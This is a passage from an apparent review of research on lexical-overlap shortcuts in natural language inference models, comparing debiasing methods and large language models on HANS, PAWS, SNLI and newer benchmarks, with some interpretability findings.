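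These results show that the method works on a second task, but because each task had its own models, they don't show that a model corrected on MNLI does better on PAWS. Like overall HANS scores, the PAWS scores can also rise just because a model rejects more pairs. If ordinary BERT answers "paraphrase" almost every time, its score of 34.5 percent means that only about a third of the pairs are paraphrases. A model that rejected every pair would then score about 65 percent, as high as the best result in the table. Without separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from attention to word order and how much from rejecting more often. PAWS is also small, with 677 pairs, and BERT-base's corrected score varied by 5.2 points between runs.

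*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) adds a third task, reading comprehension. Its test set, ALSQA, pairs each question with a passage that contains most of the question's words. As with PAWS, the models tested on it have their own training set, SQuAD 2.0.

Models also miss entailments when the hypothesis shares few words with the premise. Rajaee and colleagues tested several correction methods over the whole range of overlap and found that the methods were not robust across it. This is unsurprising, because making a model stricter about high overlap wouldn't obviously make it more accepting of low overlap.

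### Tests of unrelated shortcuts

Correcting one shortcut can make a model worse on tests of others. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with reweighting (RW) and with product of experts (PoE), targeting one of three shortcuts at a time. The inputs to the three shortcut-only models were overlap features, the hypothesis alone, and the lengths of the two sentences alone. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs.

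| Test | Ordinary | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis only, RW | Hypothesis only, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| MNLI, misleading hypotheses | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Misleading word pairs | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
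| Word meaning | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Four general datasets (average) | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The overlap methods raised the HANS score by five to seven points but lowered scores on four of the other tests. The largest losses, of three to four points, were on MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain words associated with the wrong label. A model that can no longer rely on overlap may rely more on other cues, such as individual words in the hypothesis. Most of the other losses were about one point, which could be chance because each score is the median of only three runs, but both methods lost accuracy on the same four tests.

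The word-meaning test is an exception, and it is evidence that the gains carry over to other high-overlap tests. The two sentences in each pair differ by only a few words, for example when one replaces a word with its opposite, so a model that relies on overlap will tend to accept the hypothesis. The overlap methods raised scores on this test by 1.4 and 2.2 points.

Conversely, correcting for sentence length lowered the HANS score by four to seven points. Liu's group tried to combine the three corrections in one model, but multiplying the three weights for each pair gave only 54.6 percent on HANS, and combining all the shortcut-only predictions in a product of experts gave 61.5. Averaging three separately reweighted models worked better, with 72.5 percent on HANS and 58.1 on the general datasets. However, ensembles often do better than single models, and the comparison did not include an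 average of three ordinary models.

Correlations between test scores don't predict how a correction will affect each test. Across 30 runs of ten different models, Liu's group found that HANS scores correlated most strongly with scores on the tests of misleading word pairs and swapped sentences. Yet the overlap methods raised HANS scores and slightly lowered scores on both of those tests. Better models tend to score higher on every test, which can produce correlations even when raising one score doesn't raise the others.

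Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that extra training on forgettable pairs did not improve scores on Naik's stress tests, on the hard subset of MNLI or on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose pairs people wrote to fool trained models. The stress tests did not improve even though one of them adds misleading negation words, and the forgettable pairs also contradict the shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction. In MNLI, negation words occur in 31.5 percent of the hypotheses labeled as contradictions and 10.4 percent of the others. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures are 9.9 and 11.5 percent. Extra training on the pairs that a hypothesis-only model forgot did raise accuracy on MNLI's hard subset, from 76.5 to 78.0 percent. A correction therefore seems to work best on the shortcut that its weak model follows.

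Two results from Ravuru and Srivastava complicate that conclusion. One of their methods, SCER, defines groups by negation alone and tries to treat them equally, but it raised BERT's score on the lexical overlap counterexamples from 10 to 36 percent. They also ran product of experts with a shortcut-only model given only the ten single words most closely tied to a label. These features cannot measure overlap, because each records only whether one word appears in one sentence. The score still rose to 40 percent on the one seed they ran, within the range of 37 to 75 percent for the full set of features.

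A possible explanation is that both methods give more weight to hard pairs in general, and hard pairs include a larger share of the counterexamples to overlap. Sentence length may have had the opposite effect in Liu's experiment because it's a poor guide to which pairs are hard. The length model correctly predicted only 41.3 percent of MNLI's labels, six points more than always giving the most common label. Whatever the reason, a gain on HANS doesn't prove that a method specifically removed a model's reliance on overlap.

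Product of experts also raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI's neutral pairs with a negation word from 62 to 71 percent. This isn't transfer, because negation was one of the shortcut-only model's features. The group has only 87 pairs, so the gain is about eight pairs.

### General NLI datasets

The methods that improve HANS scores make almost no difference on SNLI. The table shows results from Ravuru and Srivastava for models trained only on MNLI. The "weighted" product of experts also gives each combination of feature and label a more equal influence.

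| Training | HANS (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 80.2 ± 0.5 |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 80.0 ± 0.5 |
| BERT, SCER | 59.6 ± 2.9 | 80.3 ± 0.6 |
| BERT, Just Train Twice | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 75.4 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 78.0 ± 1.1 | 84.7 ± 0.3 |
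| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 84.4 ± 0.4 |
| RoBERTa, Just Train Twice | 72.5 ± 0.3 | 81.9 ± 0.3 |

Product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 11 points, but its SNLI score rose by only 0.15 points, less than the variation between seeds. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, without any correction, raised HANS by 22 points and SNLI by four. Liu's group found SNLI scores that nearly matched these for the two ordinary models, 80.0 percent for BERT and 84.2 percent for RoBERTa, and RoBERTa also led by four points on the average of their four general datasets. Better pretraining therefore improves performance on both kinds of test more than any of these losses does. RoBERTa's gain on SNLI also shows that the dataset is hard enough to register an improvement.

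Scores on ANLI, whose pairs were collected in three rounds, also show no sign of a gain. BERT trained with product of experts scored 22.9, 28.4 and 29.9 percent on the three rounds, an average of 27.1. SCER's HANS score was four points lower, but its ANLI scores were nearly identical at 23.2, 28.3 and 30.0 percent. Liu and colleagues report 27.7 percent for ordinary BERT. RoBERTa averaged 29.7 percent with product of experts, compared with 29.4 for Liu and colleagues' ordinary model. The two groups trained their models separately, so small differences mean little. All these scores are below the 33 percent that guessing would give, because ANLI's makers favored pairs that trained models got wrong.

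Some of the corrections make performance worse. Just Train Twice lowered BERT's SNLI score by almost five points. LEACE, which erases the directions that represent the shortcuts from the model's final vector, lowered BERT's score on the same dataset to 62.6 percent. In Liu's experiments, both overlap methods lowered the average on the four general datasets by more than a point. The generated training data of Wu and colleagues, however, produced a small average gain on robustness tests other than HANS.

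NLI models can also classify other text, for example by judging whether a film review entails a statement that the review is positive. Ravuru and Srivastava tested their models on film reviews and news topics without further training. With product of experts, BERT gained 0.8 points on the reviews and lost 5.8 on the news, although its news scores varied by five to eight points between seeds. RoBERTa lost one to two points on each. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that removing the shortcuts also removes surface patterns that help with these tasks.

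More varied training data raised scores on both HANS and the general datasets in Liu's experiments. RoBERTa trained on MNLI alone scored 72.0 percent on HANS and averaged 62.0 percent on the general datasets. Trained on MNLI, SNLI, ANLI and a collection that recasts other language tasks as NLI, it scored 77.0 and 63.4 percent. A model trained only on ANLI did worse on HANS than the one trained only on MNLI, scoring 57.9 percent.

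### What the flat scores mean

A model that improves greatly on HANS but not on SNLI may have learned only the patterns in HANS, or it may have learned something general that SNLI has too few counterexamples to show.

A rough calculation suggests that SNLI scores can show little about whether the gains carry over. If SNLI's 9,824 test pairs are split equally among the three labels, and each label has the share of subset hypotheses that Gururangan's group found in SNLI, the test set includes about 288 valid subset hypotheses and 13 counterexamples. On HANS, training BERT with product of experts raised the share of counterexamples it rejected from 5 to 33 percent and lowered the share of valid hypotheses it accepted from 99 to 95 percent. The same changes on SNLI would correct about four pairs and get about 13 others wrong, lowering the score by 0.1 points. Scores vary several times more than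 that between seeds, so we should expect a flat SNLI score even if everything BERT learned carries over.

However, this explains only why fixing the counterexamples has no visible effect. Overlap influences far more pairs than those in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MNLI, 88.5 percent of entailed pairs share more than two words, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that removing this feature lowered a model's probability for "entailment" by 15 points on average. If a correction had replaced overlap with a better way of judging meaning, it should have helped with many of these pairs, and SNLI scores would have risen. The unchanged scores are therefore evidence against a broad improvement in reasoning, though not against a narrower one on counterexamples.

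The idea that models learn only the test's patterns fits some methods better than others. A model trained on pairs from the HANS templates has been exposed to the patterns, and BERT's errors on passives show that it sometimes memorizes them. But it did well on the short comparatives, and it should have failed on comparatives if it had learned nothing else. A model trained with product of experts isn't trained on any HANS sentences, so it can't have memorized them.

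The model may instead have become stricter about high overlap in general. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues varied the cutoff, the probability a model must give "entailment" for that to count as its answer. With a very high cutoff, ordinary BERT could already separate HANS's valid hypotheses from the invalid ones. After extra training on forgettable pairs, the best cutoff was 0.5. Part of the gain on HANS therefore comes from using a distinction that BERT could already make. This would help on tests full of counterexamples, such as HANS and PAWS, and do nothing for SNLI, where the usual cutoff already works. One could test this by raising the cutoff for ordinary BERT and measuring how much of the gain from product of experts remains.

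HANS scores can also be misleadingly high or low because HANS is so unlike ordinary NLI data. The classifier in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* scored poorly on HANS despite being designed to resist overlap, perhaps because its input contains almost no masked words when the sentences come from HANS.

Some general datasets may be more sensitive to overlap bias than SNLI. Rajaee and colleagues also tested BERT on WANLI, whose pairs were written by a language model and labeled by crowdworkers. BERT's accuracy on WANLI fell from 58 percent before fine-tuning to 46 percent after 512 MNLI examples per label, while it learned to accept nearly every hypothesis in HANS. The decline on WANLI may have other causes. Balancing a sample of 32 examples per label for overlap helped on the HANS counterexamples but raised WANLI accuracy by only two points,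 about the size of the variation between runs.

The two readings predict different results on naturally written counterexamples. SNLI's training set has about 549,000 pairs, so by Gururangan's figures it contains roughly 730 such counterexamples, and a model trained only on MNLI has seen none of them. Rajaee's group found that ordinary BERT rejects 13 percent of SNLI's invalid subset hypotheses. A corrected model should stay near that figure if it has learned only to handle HANS, but should improve about as much as it did on HANS if it has learned something general, provided it still accepts the valid subset hypotheses. Some of the 730 labels will be wrong, which limits the maximum score, but an increase of 20 or 30 points would still be easy to see.

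## Whether large language models make the same error

Most of the models discussed so far have at most a few hundred million parameters and were fine-tuned on NLI data before testing. Large language models have billions of parameters and can attempt the task from an instruction alone. The imbalance in MNLI directly explains errors only in models fine-tuned on it. If a model that only receives a prompt accepts invalid subset hypotheses, the cause must lie earlier in its training or in the prompt.

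The boundary between the two groups is blurred, because developers usually train chat models on large collections of instructions with answers. One such collection, Flan 2021, includes MNLI. A chat model may therefore have learned from MNLI's labels even if the tester does not train it further.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand pairs

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs. By McCoy's counts, a random sample of that size contains five or six entailed subset pairs, and about half of such samples contain no counterexample. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,200 MNLI pairs and on all of HANS. MNLI accuracy is higher than in earlier experiments partly because the paper merged neutral and contradiction into one label.

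| Model and training | MNLI | HANS: follows | HANS: does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama, advice added to the training prompts | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama, Contrastive Prior Steering | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen, advice added to the training prompts | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen, Contrastive Prior Steering | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

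After ordinary training, Llama accepted nearly every valid hypothesis and 61 percent of the invalid ones. It makes the same error as BERT but less often; BERT accepted almost all the counterexamples after training on a few hundred examples. The two large models did about as well as RoBERTa-base, which rejected 48 percent of the counterexamples in Rajaee's experiments after training on all of MNLI. Larger models with more pretraining seem to need fewer labeled examples but still make the error.

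### Training against a description of the shortcut

Contrastive Prior Steering, the method in the table's third and sixth rows, uses two written descriptions of how to do the task. The good one tells the model to use the full meaning of both sentences, and not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words or is a subsequence or constituent of it. The bad one tells the model to follow exactly those heuristics. For each training pair, the method works as follows:

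1. Compute the ordinary loss L₀, the negative log probability of the correct label given the pair.
2. Put the good description before the pair and compute the loss again. This gives L₊.
3. Put the bad description there instead. This gives L₋.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the combined loss

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

Here λ sets the influence of the descriptions, and γ, set to 0.1, keeps the subtracted term small. Lowering L raises the probability of the correct label in the first two cases and reduces it when the bad description is present. At test time the model receives only the pair.

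The effect of the subtracted term depends on the pair. If a subset hypothesis is entailed, the bad description leads to the right label, so the term trains the model not to follow it. For a counterexample, the bad description leads to the wrong label, and the term trains the model to follow it. The first case is more common in MNLI, where overlap usually points to the right answer. The paper acknowledges that its analysis doesn't fully explain why this should change the model's answers when neither description is present.

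On HANS, the method raised the rejection rate for counterexamples by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen. Acceptance of valid hypotheses fell by only 1.2 and 0.2 points, so most of the gain comes from better discrimination. Adding the good description to the training prompts helped Llama by three points and made Qwen slightly worse. The paper did not use HANS to choose settings, but the good description names all three heuristics that HANS tests. Writing such a description requires knowing the shortcut in advance, as did choosing the overlap features by hand in earlier methods.

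The method worked much better on an artificial task in which every training example fits two rules. For instance, given the inputs 13 and 17 and the output 15, a model could add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second. After ordinary training on 200 such examples, Llama followed the first rule on 65 percent of the test cases where the two rules give different answers, and the second on 35 percent. Contrastive Prior Steering raised the first rule's share to 96 percent when the descriptions favored that rule, and the second rule's share to 100 percent when they favored the second.

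In that task, a description can specify which number to use. The gain on HANS may have been smaller because a warning about word overlap doesn't show a model how to parse "The managers near the scientist resigned". The researchers also ran a control on the artificial task but not on HANS. They kept all three versions of each example but added L₋ instead of subtracting it, and the scores were only 60 and 84 percent. Without that control on HANS, it is unclear whether the subtraction also matters there or whether training with both descriptions would have been enough.

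### Rewriting the data until overlap is uninformative

*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* changes the training data instead of the loss. Its goal is that a feature B, such as the amount of overlap, should reveal nothing about the label Y. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits, the information gain should be zero:

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) = 0

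This holds when P(Y | B) = P(Y). If all labels are equally common, each value of the feature must then occur equally often with every label. The method pursues this in five steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the original data, and use an automatic procedure to find features that the model relies on. For NLI and for paraphrase detection, the most prominent one was word overlap.
2. Divide the pairs into three groups by overlap: below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6.
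3. Calculate the smallest number of pairs to rewrite so that the labels are roughly balanced within each group.
4. Have Llama rewrite those pairs to change their overlap while keeping the label, and check the result. After three failed attempts, give up on the pair.
5. Fine-tune a new copy of the model on the balanced data.

The training data contained 10,000 pairs from MNLI and examples of other tasks. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 9B on the data Llama had rewritten. The table shows percent accuracy after training on the original data and after training on the rewritten data.

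| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 → 83.8 | 76.2 → 75.7 |
| HANS | 69.4 → 72.3 | 65.5 → 67.0 |
| SNLI | 71.2 → 75.2 | 63.6 → 65.8 |
| PAWS | 62.2 → 65.3 | 57.1 → 60.5 |

The gains on HANS are small but larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.2 to 0.4 points. The breadth of the overlap groups may limit the gains. A hypothesis with 70 percent overlap counts as high, so the method can balance the top group without producing any counterexamples in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, the kind BERT accepted most often. Pairs with such a hypothesis are so rare in MNLI that, by McCoy's counts, knowing whether a pair has one removes only about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about entailment on average. A dataset can therefore have an information gain very close to zero and still contain almost no counterexamples to the rule.

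The four-point gain on SNLI is more surprising, because the methods that improved BERT on HANS left its SNLI score unchanged. But Llama started unusually low, below the roughly 80 percent that BERT gets when trained only on MNLI, so it had more room to improve. The rewriting also balances the group with low overlap, which should teach the model that a hypothesis can follow even if it shares few words with the premise. That could matter more for SNLI than the handful of counterexamples there, although the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

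### Models that only receive a prompt

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models without further training, and later added two versions of Llama 3. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three heuristics. The models chose among the three usual labels, so random guessing would reject 67 percent of the invalid hypotheses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained only an instruction.

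| Model | Follows: lexical overlap | Follows: subsequence | Follows: constituent | Does not follow: lexical overlap | Does not follow: subsequence | Does not follow: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 100 | 74 | 80 |
| Gemini Pro | 81 | 89 | 78 | 98 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 59 | 68 | 84 | 58 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94 | 100 | 84 | 97 | 40 | 11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 88 | 79 | 89 | 48 | 40 |
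| Llama 2 13B | 99 | 100 | 96 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 58 | 49 | 96 | 74 | 76 |

GPT-4 rejected every invalid hypothesis in the lexical overlap group, including the swaps and passives that BERT failed on. It still accepted about a quarter of the invalid subsequences and a fifth of the invalid constituents. Most of the other models show the same order of difficulty as fine-tuned RoBERTa, scoring well on reordered words and much worse on runs of words and clauses copied unchanged from the premise. This suggests that the order of difficulty depends more on the sentences than on training on MNLI.

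Some of the scores overstate how well the models distinguish valid hypotheses from invalid ones. Mistral rejected many counterexamples, but it also rejected about half the valid hypotheses. Llama 3 70B accepted 84 percent of the valid constituent hypotheses and 89 percent of the invalid ones, so it did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. Llama 2 13B accepted almost every hypothesis in the last two groups and comes closest to the pattern of a fine-tuned BERT.

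Added statements hurt GPT-4's accuracy more than word overlap did. When Yuan and colleagues added irrelevant true statements such as "and green is not red" to ordinary MNLI hypotheses, its accuracy fell from 86 to 54 percent, and it predicted contradiction more often. In paraphrase detection, GPT-4 scored 74 percent on ordinary Quora questions and 64 percent on PAWS, while Gemini Pro fell from 76 to 47 percent.

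*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of shortcuts in prompted models, separates instinctive shortcuts, which a model brings to any prompt, from acquired shortcuts, which it picks up from examples in the prompt. The survey lists overlap as acquired, but the models in the table saw no examples, so at least part of their preference for overlap must come from training. Song and colleagues name pretraining and instruction tuning as possible sources of instinctive shortcuts, and note that few researchers have studied the role of instruction tuning. The prompted results cannot show which stage is responsible without a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without NLI data.

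### Examples and step-by-step reasoning

The prompt can change the results considerably. Yuan and colleagues also tried prompts with three labeled MNLI examples, and prompts that asked for a step-by-step analysis before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The scores in the table are averages over the three heuristics.

| Model | Instruction only: follows | Instruction only: does not follow | Three examples: follows | Three examples: does not follow | Step by step: follows | Step by step: does not follow |
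|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 | 85 | 94 | 88 | 96 | 85 |
| Gemini Pro | 83 | 65 | 95 | 53 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 61 | 94 | 24 | 73 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 82 | 77 | 63 | 77 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69 | 43 | 100 | 3 | 72 | 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98 | 16 | 92 | 24 | 55 | 58 |

After seeing three examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B accepted nearly everything. Three random MNLI pairs will rarely include a subset hypothesis, so the models are unlikely to have learned the overlap rule from them. The examples probably made the models more inclined to answer "entailment" for pairs that look closely related. GPT-3.5's rejection rate dropped by 37 points, but it also accepted more of the valid hypotheses, so its average accuracy over both halves fell only from 63 to 59 percent.

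Examples taken from the shortcut tests had a better effect on GPT-3.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it still did worse with these examples than with the instruction alone, which is true of its scores on invalid subsequences and constituents. But its average score over valid and invalid hypotheses rose on all three heuristics, from 77 to 88 percent on lexical overlap, from 58 to 69 on subsequences and from 54 to 59 on constituents. A few relevant examples evidently helped it tell valid hypotheses from invalid ones.

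The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is similarly mixed. The paper highlights Llama 2 13B, whose rejection rate for invalid constituents rose from 1 to 42 percent. But its acceptance of valid constituents fell from 96 to 54 percent, so it got no better at telling the two apart. Mistral's average over both halves did improve, from 68 to 75 percent. GPT-4 rejected more of the constituent counterexamples (94 percent, up from 80) but fewer of the subsequence ones (61 percent, down from 74).

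In its written analysis, a model can present the shortcut as an argument. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis that the professor recommended the bankers "simply restates the same idea". In another case, a model misread "the doctors that believed the managers" as "the doctors believed that the managers", and concluded that the managers had probably done what the sentence attributes to the doctors. Asking a model for its reasoning gives it a chance to analyze the sentence, but the analysis can still be wrong.

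Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they give no reasoning, but the larger models in these comparisons are mainly more willing to answer "entailment", so the evidence for a growing shortcut is weaker than it appears from the counterexample scores alone. With three examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rejected 56 percent of counterexamples, while the two larger models rejected 24 and 3 percent, in order of size. But the smallest model also accepted only 59 percent of the valid hypotheses, so its answers were close to chance. Its average accuracy across counterexamples and valid hypotheses was 57 percent, against 58 and 51 percent for the larger two. With only an instruction, Llama 3 8B and 70B had nearly the same average, about 71 percent.

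### Newer models

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports overall HANS scores for three newer open models, without extended reasoning. With only an instruction, Qwen3-235B scored 76.2 percent, Gemma 3 27B scored 73.7 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.5. Adding three MNLI examples, one for each label, raised the scores to 79.8, 76.5 and 69.9. The Llama score is close to the 69 to 70 percent that Llama models of that size reached after fine-tuning in the two experiments above, so fine-tuning on MNLI doesn't seem to be what limits its score. However, the paper doesn't report separate scores for valid hypotheses and counterexamples.

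One way to check whether a model leans towards one label in general is to correct for the lean and see whether its score rises. Sun and colleagues tried batch calibration, which estimates a model's preference for each label from its answers to many inputs and compensates for it. With only an instruction in the prompt, this raised HANS scores by at most 0.6 points. Another method, which identifies biases and adds warnings about them to the prompt, raised the score by two points for Qwen3 and by less than one for the other models. Calibration should have helped more if a misplaced cutoff were the main problem.

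The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 on 3,000 MNLI pairs with more than 80 percent overlap and equal numbers of each label. It answered "entailment" for 43 percent of them, "neutral" for 21 percent and "contradiction" for 35 percent. On pairs with less than 20 percent overlap, it answered "entailment" for 32 percent and "neutral" for 37 percent. Its biases are in the same directions as BERT's, but much smaller.

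Even this lean may partly reflect errors in the labels. High-overlap pairs in MNLI are mostly entailments, so a sample with equal numbers of each label contains a far larger share of neutral pairs, including any mislabeled ones, than a random sample would. If an annotator wrongly marked an entailed pair as neutral, a correct answer from GPT-5.1 would count as evidence of bias.

Sun and colleagues built MB-Ben-5, a benchmark of 6,000 pairs, to test several shortcuts at once. Every pair has five features that favor "entailment". The hypothesis is shorter than the premise, shares more than 80 percent of its words, has a similar meaning according to an automatic measure, and contains a word like "might". For the fifth feature, the premise gives someone with a unisex name a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis calls this person "he". Each pair in a second set, MB-Ben-3, has three of the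 five features. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 33.

| Model | Three features | Three features, extended reasoning | Five features | Five features, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

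Sun and colleagues conclude that simple biases still mislead these models when they occur together, and that extended reasoning helps too little to justify the extra computation. The models made more errors on neutral and contradicting pairs than on entailed ones, but word overlap is probably not the main reason. The neutral pairs in MB-Ben-5 are neutral only because the premise never says that the person is a man. If the premise says that Morgan is a plumber who builds furniture, most readers would take "He might build furniture" to be about Morgan and accept it.

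GPT-5.1's results on single features support this reading. In a label-balanced test that paired men with mostly male occupations, it answered "neutral" for only 6 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent in the test of high overlap. The share was also 6 percent for mostly female occupations, where it usually answered "contradiction". How the model treats gender therefore affects its answers much more than overlap does. This would also explain why extended reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by 17 points on the set with three features but by only one point on the set with five, where every neutral pair depends on gender. Extended reasoning can correct a careless reading, but it won't necessarily make a model interpret "he" the way the benchmark's labels require.

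Some of the other labels are debatable too. In one pair labeled as a contradiction, a trader promises to organize holiday meals only if 30 boxes of food arrive, and 11 arrive. The hypothesis is that he "perhaps" organized them after delivering 30 boxes himself. "Neutral" would be a defensible answer.

The scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 come only from this benchmark, so they do not measure how often those models would accept the invalid hypotheses in HANS. Results for GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama do not settle the question for the strongest models of late 2026 either, because those models are several generations newer. A direct test would take few resources and would need separate scores for valid hypotheses and counterexamples, with and without extended reasoning. It would preferably use new sentences, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in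 the models' training data.

### Syntax and word overlap inside the models

Test scores cannot show whether a model lacks the relevant syntax or fails to use it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, which raised a Gemma model's HANS accuracy by amplifying certain attention heads, found those heads by activation patching. The researchers ran a model on two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". They copied the output of one component from the first run into the second and measured how the prediction of the next word changed. The sentence with "who" can end after "liked", while the one with "that" still needs an object such as "her". If copying one head's output makes the model more likely to end the second sentence after "liked", that head carries information about the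 missing object.

The same few heads mattered across seven constructions with displaced phrases, and amplifying them in another model, Pythia 1B, also improved its judgments of subject-verb agreement across intervening phrases. These heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally. Gemma's gain on HANS grew steadily with amplification, from 1.2 points at 1.2 times the normal strength to 2.6 points at 1.5 times. That pattern is less likely to be a fluke than a single better score, although the researchers ran each setting only once. A large gain was unlikely because only a few of HANS's thirty templates contain relative clauses, the construction closest to the ones used to find the heads.

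Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of shared words in every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to measure similarity. Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor.

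Failures occurred at every depth. They were most common around the middle layers and became rarer towards the end, especially in instruction-tuned models. The presence of easily readable input words in the representation does not fully explain the failures, because a linear probe recovered those words least well in the middle layers, where failures peaked. The two similarity models almost always passed when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only a property or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

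Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between representations of whole sentences and did not test NLI. A model given the premise and hypothesis in one prompt can compare their words directly through attention, so it might represent the two sentences as similar and still reject the inference. The results matter more for software that relies on similarity alone.

Automatic evaluation of summaries is one example. Rizwan and colleagues took news articles with human-written summaries and had a language model write a distractor for each, a text full of matching words that was not a summary. They scored both texts with two common metrics. BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary in 20 percent of cases. BERTScore, which compares the representations of individual words, did worse than chance, rating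 the distractor at least as highly in 64 percent.
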